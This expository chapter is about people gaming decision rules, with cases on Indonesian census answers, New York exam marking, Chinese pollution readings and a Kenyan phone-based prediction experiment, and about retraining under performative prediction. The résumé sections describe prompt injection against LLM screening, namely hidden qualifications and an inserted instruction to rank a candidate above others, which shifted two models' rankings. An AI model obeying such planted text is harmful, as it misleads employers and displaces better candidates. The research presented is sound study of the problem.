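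Six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 290,000 households about all four possessions. In provinces where the census had included the television question, people were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report having a flat-screen television. About 11% of households reported having one, so this is a 15% reduction. After another year the difference had disappeared. There was no detectable effect on reports of rooms, toilets or SIM cards in either year.

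Banerjee and colleagues chose televisions because they could get sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85 to 90% of the market. If the whole fall in reported ownership had been real, television sales in those provinces would have dropped by 61% within six months. They did not drop at all, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the fall was misreporting. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

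The effect on reports is probably not due to chance, since it remains significant after a correction for testing four possessions. It is less secure without the statistical controls that Banerjee and colleagues used to sharpen the comparison, because it then fails the corrected test. They suggest that only reports of televisions changed because a television, unlike a bathroom, is easy to hide from a visitor. By their calculation, denying a television would also have raised many households' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other possessions.

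The survey in which people hid their televisions had no connection with benefits. People who had learned from the census that televisions mattered seem to have stayed cautious with the next official who asked. A targeting rule can therefore distort the statistics a government uses to measure poverty. The experiment can't show how much people lied in the census itself, because the census didn't ask about televisions in the other provinces, which leaves no answers to compare.

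A simpler rule might change what people buy or build. Banerjee and colleagues mention the tax on windows in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, which led people to board them up. Everybody knew that rule and could work out how much tax each window added. The Indonesian formula uses 34 characteristics and only a small group knows the weights, so people would have little reason to give up a television to influence the result of a census several years away.

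### New York exams near the pass mark

High-school students in New York State have to pass Regents Examinations in five core subjects to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked them, including the essays. Only the markers had the charts that convert marks into final scores, so students couldn't aim for exactly 65, and any pile-up there had to come from the marking.

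*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, examines 1.6 million New York City core exams from 2004 to 2010. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

To turn such spikes into an estimate of how many scores teachers had raised, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution while ignoring the scores near the cutoffs. The curve gives the share of exams $\hat F_s$ that one would expect at each score $s$ without manipulation. If $F_s$ is the actual share and $c$ the cutoff, the share of exams that teachers moved is

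$$\hat\beta = \tfrac12\Big[\sum_{s<c}\big(\hat F_s - F_s\big) + \sum_{s\ge c}\big(F_s - \hat F_s\big)\Big],$$

where both sums cover only scores near the cutoff. The first sum counts the exams missing from just below it and the second counts the extra ones at or just above it. They should be the same exams, so averaging the two reduces the error. For example, if the curve predicts that 10% of exams will score from 60 to 64 and only 6% do, and there are 4% too many at 65 or slightly above, then teachers raised 4% of all exams, or 40% of those that would have just failed.

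The estimates were about 6% of all core exams and 44% of those close enough to a cutoff for slightly generous grading to change the result.

Some of this might have been honest. Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, and re-marking only near-failures corrects harsh marking but not lenient marking. That can't be the main explanation, though, because manipulation was somewhat more common in English and social studies, where the rule didn't apply. Essays in those subjects probably gave teachers more room to adjust scores.

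Two reforms provide the best evidence. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that fell just short, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central locations, and manipulation disappeared. If the design of the exams had caused the spikes, they would have continued after both changes.

Dee and colleagues found that neither school accountability nor performance pay explained the manipulation, even though the city graded schools partly on their pass rates. Within a school, the amount of manipulation depended on which teachers marked the exam. Teachers raised 24% of marginal scores at the 10th-percentile school and almost 60% at the 90th-percentile school. Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was altruism, meaning that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

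Raising scores didn't help every student. By comparing outcomes before and after the reforms, Dee and colleagues estimate that a raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses for a more advanced diploma. They suggest that weaker students avoided dropping out, while some stronger ones moved on without relearning introductory material they hadn't mastered. In the lender example, a bad borrower who gets a loan still defaults, but an exam decision changes what the student does next, so a wrong pass can turn out well or badly.

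Results from other school systems vary. Dee and colleagues cite Jacob and Levitt (2003), who found test manipulation in about 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms, and Lavy (2009), who found that a teacher incentive scheme in Israel had no effect on manipulation.

### Pollution readings in China

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality to the central government, which judged them by it. When the government suspected tampering, it replaced local reporting with automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) measured what happened to the readings on the day of the switch. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the study used news reports to date the switch in each of 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations in total.

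Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately after cities switched to automatic monitoring, and stayed up. If the automatic readings are right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. A real increase in pollution is an unlikely explanation, because cities switched on different days and the jump came at the switch. It is harder to rule out that the new instruments read higher than the old ones even without cheating. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, and a difference between instruments wouldn't obviously depend on a city's income. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

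Cities had tampered with their figures in other ways before. From about 2008 to 2012 they reported their own number of "blue sky days", and Ghanem and Zhang showed in 2014 that readings bunched at the cutoff for such a day. This history comes from a discussant's slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a paper that traces under-reporting to collusive ties that formed after a reform. Moving the measuring to someone else may therefore work only until the people with a stake in the results gain influence over the new measurers.

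### Hidden text in résumés

Many employers now use large language models to screen job applications, and some applicants hide text in their résumés that software reads but people don't see. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a language model will process in order to steer the result. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for such text and flagged 2,030, about 1%.

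Their long-run dataset has résumés from the applicant-tracking systems of many employers between 2019 and 2025.

| Period | Share of résumés flagged |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 to 2023 | 0.6–0.8% |
| 2024 | about 1.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

A second dataset, from hireEZ's own matching product, starts in July 2024 and shows a similar recent decline, from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the number of such résumés there still grew, because applications grew faster than the share fell. They guess, without testing either idea, that publicity about prompt injection caused the earlier rise in the share and that applicants became more careful once employers noticed. In the long-run data, a change in the mix of employers sampled could also have affected the share.

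Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden qualifications, mostly lists of skills, rather than instructions to the model. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to match keyword searches. The hidden text is closer to the unread books in Hardt and colleagues' school-admissions example than to a computer attack, because it is meant to make the applicant look better on features the screening already rewards.

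The detector first looks for text that a reader wouldn't see, and then a language model judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. In a manual check, about 86% of the résumés it flagged did contain deliberately hidden text. The false positives were mostly design elements or leftovers from templates. If that rate holds for all 2,030 flagged résumés, about 1,750 were genuine cases, or 0.9% of all résumés. Zhang and colleagues still call their reported prevalence a conservative lower bound, because the detector must also miss some cases. They inspected 100 résumés that it and a second detector had passed as clean and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of the résumés passed as clean, three times the prevalence they report.

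All the résumés came through one company. The records also don't include who got an interview, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the hidden text worked.

### When many applicants do it

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested whether this kind of text works by asking a language model to rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job. All ten candidates had the same experience, but one résumé contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications. It either praised the candidate or told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else.

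| Model | Extra sentence | Average places gained | Rounds in which the candidate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | praise | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | instruction | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | praise | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | instruction | 2.4 | 60% |

The average starting rank among ten candidates is 5.5, so the average gain from adding the sentence cannot exceed 4.5 places, and the gain with DeepSeek's model was close to this limit. The gain shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek's model, it approached zero once about eight of the ten had done so.

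Much of this decline is arithmetic and would occur even if the sentence kept its full effect on the model. If $k$ of the ten candidates use the sentence and the model ranks them all above the rest, they fill the top $k$ places and gain $(10-k)/2$ places on average. That is 4.5 places for one candidate, 2.5 for five, one for eight and none for all ten. Baxi and colleagues measure gains against a pool where nobody uses the sentence, which suits an employer who wants to know how distorted the ranking is. An applicant would compare using it with not using it, given what the others do. If the other nine use it and the model ranks them first, an applicant who abstains comes last. Applicants can therefore still have a reason to use the sentence when the average gain is zero, much as sound borrowers in the lender's example have to reach 80 to get a loan they would otherwise have got.

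In another version, half of the ten candidates had ten years of experience and the other half had five. When DeepSeek's model ranked them, a less experienced candidate who added the instruction rose by 6.5 places on average, enough to finish at or near the top, while a more experienced candidate who added it rose by 2.0. An employer relying on the ranking could therefore miss better candidates.

Baxi and colleagues used one job advertisement, small pools and two models that are no longer current. Real systems often extract skills and work history before ranking anyone. Most applicants in Zhang and colleagues' data added hidden qualifications, which differ from the sentences Baxi and colleagues used. It remains unclear whether hidden qualifications work and whether their benefit fades as more applicants use them.

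Applicants can also openly use a language model to rewrite a résumé so that it scores well. Baxi and colleagues worry that people who already face barriers may have less access to such tools and to coaching. If so, their manipulation cost is higher, and a standard set to account for rewriting will shut out some qualified people among them. Among proposed safeguards, they cite *Two Tickets Are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which is about keeping hiring fair and accurate when applicants use language models strategically.

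### What the cases have in common

Bunching at a cutoff was strongest where somebody knew the formula and controlled the score. Colombian officials were in that position from 1997, as were New York teachers, who had the conversion charts and graded the exams. Borrowers neither know the formula nor control their scores, which may be why Jagadeesan and colleagues found no spike in US credit scores. The exact best response of the Stackelberg model therefore seems to describe insiders better than the applicants it was meant for. Bunching is also the response that researchers know how to look for. A rule without a cutoff would produce no bunching, and people who overshoot a cutoff by varying amounts produce much fainter bunching.

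In Colombia, New York and China, intermediaries (officials or teachers) changed the features of the people being judged. They had their own reasons, and their main risk was being caught. Estimating how hard it is for a family to become poorer, or for a student to learn more algebra, would not have shown the institution how far the scores could move. In the standard game, the institution can respond only by choosing another rule, but a higher pass mark would have given teachers a different band of students to help. New York kept its pass mark and changed who did the marking.

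Where researchers could separate what people reported from what they did, people changed their reports but not their behavior. This matches the best response, which is to take the easiest route to approval. A lender that publishes its rule should therefore expect applicants to falsify their files before they repay their debts, unless it checks the files.

The cases also include null results. Indonesians didn't stop buying televisions or SIM cards, Israeli teachers didn't respond to the incentive scheme by inflating scores, and about 99% of résumés had no detectable hidden text although adding it costs almost nothing. (Researchers also tend to look where they already suspect manipulation, so the average rule probably suffers less than these cases do.)

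The lender does better with a threshold of 60 than with 80 if fewer than half of the people who could profitably game do so. If the share is 1%, as for hidden text, raising the threshold to counter gaming would increase the proportion of applicants misjudged from 0.2% to 19.8%. With New York's 44%, it would increase from 8.8% to 11.2%. At the New York schools with the most manipulation, where the share was almost 60%, the higher threshold does better. These comparisons are rough, since job applicants have other ways to game and a teacher's generosity differs from a borrower's effort. They also assume that no one would raise their score by more than 20 points. Unlike the field experiment in Kenya, none of these studies measured what it cost people to change a feature.

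## A field experiment in Kenya that measured the cost of manipulation

To set the right threshold, a lender has to know what it costs applicants to change each feature in their files. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured those costs for smartphone owners in Nairobi and used them to build a strategy-robust rule. They then paid people according to either that rule or an ordinary one and compared how well the two rules performed. As far as they know, nobody had trained such a rule on data and tested it on people who could game it.

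They chose phones because digital credit apps in Kenya already compute credit scores from how borrowers use their phones. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding. Some borrowers work out what the apps reward. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had studied one lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a single day and vanished.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves. Instead, their app recorded the phone use of 1,557 people and paid them each week by a formula. In the last weeks of the study, the formula predicted a fact about each person, such as income, that the researchers already knew from a survey. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so any response to the formula was gaming.

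### Paying for one behaviour at a time

In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, and the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks it paid a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. Some amounts were negative, so people lost money for each call or text.

To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the payment is linear in behaviour, $\pi(x) = \alpha + \beta^\top x$, and that the cost of moving away from one's natural behaviour $x_i^0$ is quadratic:

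$$c_i(x) = \tfrac12\,(x - x_i^0)^\top C_i\,(x - x_i^0).$$

The behaviour that gives person $i$ the most money after cost is then

$$x_i^*(\beta) = x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta,$$

or natural behaviour plus the inverse cost times the weights of the rule. With one behaviour this is easy to check. If each extra call pays $\beta$ and making $d$ extra calls costs $\tfrac12 c\,d^2$, then one more call costs about $c\,d$. A person keeps calling until that equals $\beta$, which happens at $d = \beta/c$. In the lender's example people either climb to the threshold or stay put, but here everyone moves a little, because every extra call pays.

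| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost $c$ (cents per action squared) | Extra actions if each pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts are thus about 14 times easier to change than calls. Averages, measures of variation, and behaviour that depends on other people tend to be harder to change.

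The estimates for individual behaviours are rough. In a simple regression, paying one cent per text raised the number of texts by an estimated 25 a week, with a standard error of 16, so the increase could be chance. A joint test over all the behaviours gave much stronger evidence that people responded to the payments (p < 0.001). The data also fit two of the model's assumptions fairly well. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to react less to deductions. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more between people, in nearly the same proportion, which fits the assumption that each person has a single level of gaming ability that applies to every behaviour.

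Paying people for one behaviour can change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring them. But about 95% of these cross-effects were estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero, and Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero in the model. This assumption can't be quite right, since a text sent at eight in the evening counts both as a text sent and as an evening text.

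### Differences in gaming ability

By the model's estimates, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Most of this variation was not explained by people's observed characteristics. People who described their technical skills as advanced found changing their behaviour only 9% easier than others did.

These differences do the damage. Suppose a rule pays 1 cent per text, and half the participants respond by sending 10 extra texts and the other half by sending 20. The institution can take 15 cents off everyone's payment, but half of the people will still get 5 cents too much and half 5 cents too little. If everyone had sent 15 extra texts, the deduction would have corrected every payment exactly. Raising the lender's threshold from 60 to 80 worked for the same reason, because every applicant could climb exactly 20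 points. If half could climb 14 points and half 28, the best single threshold would misjudge 7% of applicants. (That split overstates the variation found in Kenya, where most people fall between the two extremes.)

Payment errors shrink quickly when a feature gets less weight. If the rule pays half a cent per text, people send 5 or 10 extra texts instead of 10 or 20, and each is worth half as much, so the errors fall from 5 cents to 1.25. An institution can therefore keep a somewhat informative feature that is easy to game, as long as it gives the feature a small weight.

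Gaming can even improve predictions if the people the institution is looking for are better at it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this in the online appendix to the published version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The ordinary rule became more accurate once people gamed it, and the robust rule was more accurate still because it gave the gamed feature more weight than it would otherwise warrant. When the people the institution wanted were worse at gaming, the ordinary rule's squared error more than tripled.

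### Two rules for guessing income

The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a standard form of linear regression. Regression chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. LASSO adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes the weight on any feature that helps only a little to exactly zero:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \frac1N \sum_i \big(y_i - \alpha - \beta^\top x_i^0\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|.$$

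Here $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ ought to get. Björkegren and colleagues set the penalty $\lambda$ high enough that the rule used at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen.

The strategy-robust rule minimises the same expression with $x_i^0 + C_i^{-1}\beta$ in place of $x_i^0$, so the weights appear twice, as in the Stackelberg model. An individual's gaming ability is unobservable, so training averages over many draws from its estimated distribution.

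| Feature | Cost $c$ | Ordinary weight (cents) | Robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

In the training data, people with higher incomes made more calls, sent fewer texts and received more. The robust rule gives calls nearly the same weight as the ordinary rule, but its weight on sent texts is almost three quarters smaller. By the response formula, an average participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and 3 fewer under the robust one. The robust rule's weights depend on both the costs and how well each feature predicts income, whereas the best rule in the separable-cost model of Hardt and colleagues took its weights from the costs alone.

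### Hidden rules and published rules

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income, a good score on an intelligence test, a spouse or advanced technical skills. Each week the researchers randomly assigned each participant a target trait and one of the two kinds of rule, and randomly decided whether to show them the rule. Participants who couldn't see the rule learned only the target and the reward. The others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders for trying out different amounts of calling and texting.

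Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated effects on behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people could see the rule, though only 17% were statistically significant. When people couldn't see the rule, 39% of the effects went in the rewarded direction, so they mostly guessed wrong. When the hidden rule was about income, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although these changes could have been noise.

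The researchers measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between what the rule paid a person and what it should have paid. A rule that is always $4 off has an error of $4. The table gives these errors in dollars, averaged over all targets, with standard errors in brackets.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-payment weeks, when nobody had a reason to game | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.73 (0.02) |
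| Rule hidden | 3.78 (0.09) | 3.71 (0.06) |
| Rule shown | 4.64 (0.16) | 4.13 (0.10) |
| Rule shown, as the model predicted | 7.81 (0.22) | 4.03 (0.03) |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). If an institution disclosed its rule and also switched to the robust one, its error would be 9.3% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule (standard error 4.2 points). The switch removes 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true share could be much smaller or larger. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 11% compared with keeping it hidden. The robust rule's advantage was 51 cents when both rules were disclosed (p = 0.021), but only 7 cents when both were hidden, which could be chance.

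These percentages differ from those in an earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), which put the cost of disclosure at 17% for the ordinary rule and 6% for the robust one.

Unlike simulated applicants, people in Nairobi could misunderstand the rule, ignore it or respond in any other way, and a robust rule built on badly wrong cost estimates would have performed worse than LASSO. The researchers estimated the costs from payments for single behaviours but tested the rules on combinations of behaviours, so the test differed from the training. Because they chose at random who saw the rule, they could also measure how much accuracy an institution loses by publishing it.

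### Where the model was wrong

The model's largest mistake was to predict an error of $7.81 for the ordinary rule when people could see it, when the actual error was $4.64. A simulation could not have revealed this mistake. An institution that relied on the model would have expected to gain $3.78 by switching to the robust rule, but would have gained $0.51, about a seventh as much. For the robust rule, the model's prediction was only 10 cents too low.

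Much of the predicted damage comes from a few people with exceptional gaming ability. Under the ordinary income rule, the model predicts that gaming would raise the error by 13 cents, but the response formula has an average participant earning only about 5 cents more by gaming, which is far too little to raise the error noticeably. People with exceptional ability may be rarer than the model assumes. Payments were also capped at 1,000 shillings, which the response formula leaves out, and the cap may have limited how much the most able people gamed the rule.

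Björkegren and colleagues partly chose how much ability varied in their model. They scaled the variation with a single number, which they first set high enough for the robust rules to differ meaningfully from the ordinary ones. They later checked this number against how people behaved and left it unchanged except in one week. With no unexplained variation, the model ranked the published rules by accuracy about as poorly as if it had assumed that nobody would respond. With too much, it ranked them even worse.

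Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential. The results fit this conclusion, since the robust rule did better even though the model greatly overestimated the danger of gaming. But because of that overestimate, the model is a poor guide to how much an institution would gain by using the method.

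### Weak predictions and small stakes

Phone use predicted income and intelligence very weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation between people ($R^2 \approx 0.03$). For intelligence, the correct payment was $10 for people who scored above the median and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 would therefore give an error of $5, and the model's estimate of the error for an ordinary rule that nobody games was $4.97. A rule this inaccurate has little accuracy to lose through gaming. Real digital lenders have more data on more varied borrowers, so gaming may reduce the accuracy of their rules more.

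For the income rule alone, the robust version had an error of $3.48 when people were shown the rule, and the ordinary version had an error of $3.68. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.495), because only 74 people saw the robust version and 90 the ordinary one. The evidence for the robust method therefore comes from the average over all the targets. Björkegren and colleagues chose the targets partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, a criterion they added after writing their study plan. They acknowledge that this tends to favour targets whose rules are sensitive to gaming. A random choice of targets would probably have shown a smaller advantage.

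The rewards for changing behaviour were also small. Average weekly payments in the shown condition were between $3.50 and $4, not far below the $4.80 of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. But people would have received most of that without changing anything, and the income rules paid only about 5 or 6 cents for ten extra calls. A borrower who crosses a lender's threshold gets the whole loan. With larger rewards, people would presumably change their behaviour more, which would make the ordinary rule worse and might increase the robust rule's advantage. But the evidence for the quadratic cost formula covers only the range of payments that the researchers tried.

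One of the researchers' checks casts some doubt on the measured cost of transparency. Some of the people who tested the final rules had earlier been paid for the same behaviours and might have learned from this. Without them, the errors for the published rules barely change, at $4.68 for the ordinary rule and $4.11 for the robust one, but the errors for the hidden rules rise to $5.12 and $4.41. In this smaller group, hiding the ordinary rule did not make it more accurate, so the 23% cost of transparency disappears. The error for the hidden ordinary rule is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, perhaps because dropping people left very few for some of the targets. The comparison between the two published rules is therefore more reliable than the measured cost of publishing them.

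### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

A lender can't easily spend months paying customers to send texts, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Of these, 158 were online workers in the United States and 13 had relevant expertise. The costs implied by their answers were only weakly correlated (0.30) with the measured costs. For the seven behaviours in the income and intelligence rules, the implied costs ranged from 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. Respondents realised that sending texts is easier to change than making calls, but they greatly underestimated the difference.

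Even these guesses were of some use for predicting income. In a simulation based on the measured costs, the published income rule had an error of $3.88 when built with LASSO, $3.64 when made robust using the survey answers, and $3.59 when made robust using the experiment. The survey answers made no difference for predicting intelligence.

An institution could instead leave out the features that are easiest to game and use LASSO on the rest. Björkegren and colleagues report that their method does better than this in simulation, but for income the gap is only one cent. LASSO had a simulated error of $3.60 when it could choose only from the harder-to-change half of the behaviours, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule. The institution would still have to know which behaviours belong in that half, but it could probably get a rough ranking from a survey or a small trial. The Nairobi experiment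 didn't include this simpler rule, so nobody knows how it would have done with real participants.

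## Retraining on data the rule has already changed

The usual remedy for gaming is to wait until applicants have responded to the rule, then refit it to the new data. This requires no estimate of manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues call each refit myopic because it treats the latest behaviour as fixed, although applicants will respond to the new rule too. Retraining may therefore never settle on a rule, and if it does, that rule may not be a good one.

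### Stable rules and best rules

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Gaming is another example, because applicants respond to a lender's threshold by changing the scores the lender sees.

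Perdomo and colleagues base their theory on a distribution map, written $D(\cdot)$. A rule has parameters $\theta$, such as a threshold or a list of weights, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of the population that results from deploying it. They assume that the map never changes, so deploying the same rule twice produces the same population. The institution doesn't know the map, but it can sample from $D(\theta)$ once it has deployed $\theta$.

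Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss from applying the rule to a person with features and label $z$. The risk of a rule on its own induced distribution, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is the error on the induced distribution from the Stackelberg model. The best rule is the one that minimises it. Retraining instead holds the population fixed while it searches for a better rule:

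$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A rule is stable if retraining on the population it induces returns the same rule. No other rule does better on that population, but another rule might do better on the different population it would induce.

Suppose a bank predicts how many payments the average borrower will miss and sets its interest rate accordingly. Borrowers miss 0.3 payments on average, plus $L$ for each missed payment that the bank predicts. The bank first predicts zero, then updates its prediction each year to match that year's average.

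| Refit | Prediction if $L=0.5$ | Prediction if $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.23 |

With $L=0.5$ the predictions approach 0.6, which is stable because $0.3 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.6$. With $L=1.2$ each correction raises the average by more than the error it corrects, so the predictions diverge.

If the spread of missed payments around the average doesn't depend on the prediction, 0.6 is also the best prediction. That changes if the outcome is yes or no. Suppose each borrower defaults with probability 0.3 plus half the predicted probability. Retraining again settles at 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.24. If the bank instead predicts that every borrower will certainly default, 80% do, and the error is only 0.20. The most accurate rule is the one that causes the most defaults, because an outcome is easier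 to predict when it is closer to certain. The bank's loss measures only accuracy and leaves out the harm to borrowers.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if it meets conditions on three quantities:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the population moves when the rule changes. It requires $W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ for every two rules. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that people would have to move to turn one population into the other.
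- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the rule changes. With a high $\gamma$, one rule is clearly better than its neighbours, and a small shift in the data doesn't move the optimum far.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the rule or the data change.

The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

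If two rules are one unit apart, their populations are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss has curvature at least $\gamma$, the refitted rule then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1. This is why the bank's predictions converge for $L=0.5$, where the distance to 0.6 halves every year, but not for $L=1.2$.

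Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable rule and any best rule:

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{best}}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the yes-or-no example, switching one borrower's outcome changes the squared error by at most 1, so $L_z=1$ and the bound is 0.5. The actual gap, between predictions of 0.6 and 1, is 0.4. If the prediction added only 0.05 instead of 0.5 to the chance of default, the bound would be 0.05 and the gap about 0.01. Retraining is therefore a reasonable substitute for finding the best rule when people respond weakly.

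*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), which is about guaranteeing coverage at a stable rule, uses a lending example to show what determines the sensitivity. Getting a loan changes a borrower's chance of repaying by $\lambda$. If the lender moves its threshold, only people between the old and new thresholds get a different decision. The sensitivity is therefore $\lambda$ times the density of applicants near the threshold, when the distance between populations is measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. A lender has the most trouble when many applicants are close to its threshold.

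*Dissecting Performative Prediction* warns that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of these conditions fails. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and no stable rule exists.

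Retraining can converge even when the guarantee does not apply. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that scores applicants by logistic regression on about 18,000 credit records. Applicants could change three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, by an amount proportional to the feature's weight. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A version that needs less computation, adjusting the rule a little each round instead of refitting it fully, also converged for weak responses, although none of the tested settings met its theoretical condition for convergence. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without requiring the loss to be convex in the rule's parameters, by slightly changing the assumption about the distribution map. The original sensitivity bound is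 still in common use, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that most earlier work on convergence relied on it.

### A lender that retrains from 60

In the earlier lending example, applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points and will repay if their true score is 60 or above. Suppose that true scores are whole numbers from 1 to 100, with one applicant at each, and that an applicant exactly 20 points short of the threshold does raise their score to meet it. Every year the lender picks the threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes on that year's records of presented scores and repayment. In a tie, it keeps its current threshold.

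Under a threshold of 60, the applicants from 40 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and join the one already there. Of the 21 people at 60, 20 default, while everyone above 60 repays. A threshold of 61 would have made one mistake instead of 20, so the lender adopts 61. The applicants from 41 to 60 then raise their scores to 61, and the lender faces nearly the same choice again.

| Threshold | Defaulters at the threshold | Repayers at the threshold | Next threshold |
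|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1 | 61 |
| 61 | 19 | 2 | 62 |
| 65 | 15 | 6 | 66 |
| 69 | 11 | 10 | 70 |
| 70 | 10 | 11 | 70 |

The lender stops at 70 because refusing everyone who scores 70 would now turn away more repayers than defaulters. It still misjudges 10% of applicants, whereas publishing 80 would lead to no mistakes. In the records collected under 70, a threshold of 80 appears to make twice as many mistakes as 70, because it would have refused 20 people who repaid. But all 20 would raise their scores to 80 if the lender announced that threshold.

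Every threshold from 70 to 80 is stable here, and a lender that starts at 60 stops at the least accurate of them. The convergence theorem, which guarantees a single stable rule, doesn't apply because the number of mistakes is not a strongly convex loss.

The outcome of retraining also depends on how the lender breaks ties between equally accurate thresholds. Under a threshold of 70, nobody presents a score between 50 and 69, so any threshold from 50 to 70 makes the same 10 mistakes on the records. Many learning methods would choose the middle of that gap, about 60. The lender would then drop to 60, gradually return to 70, and repeat this cycle forever.

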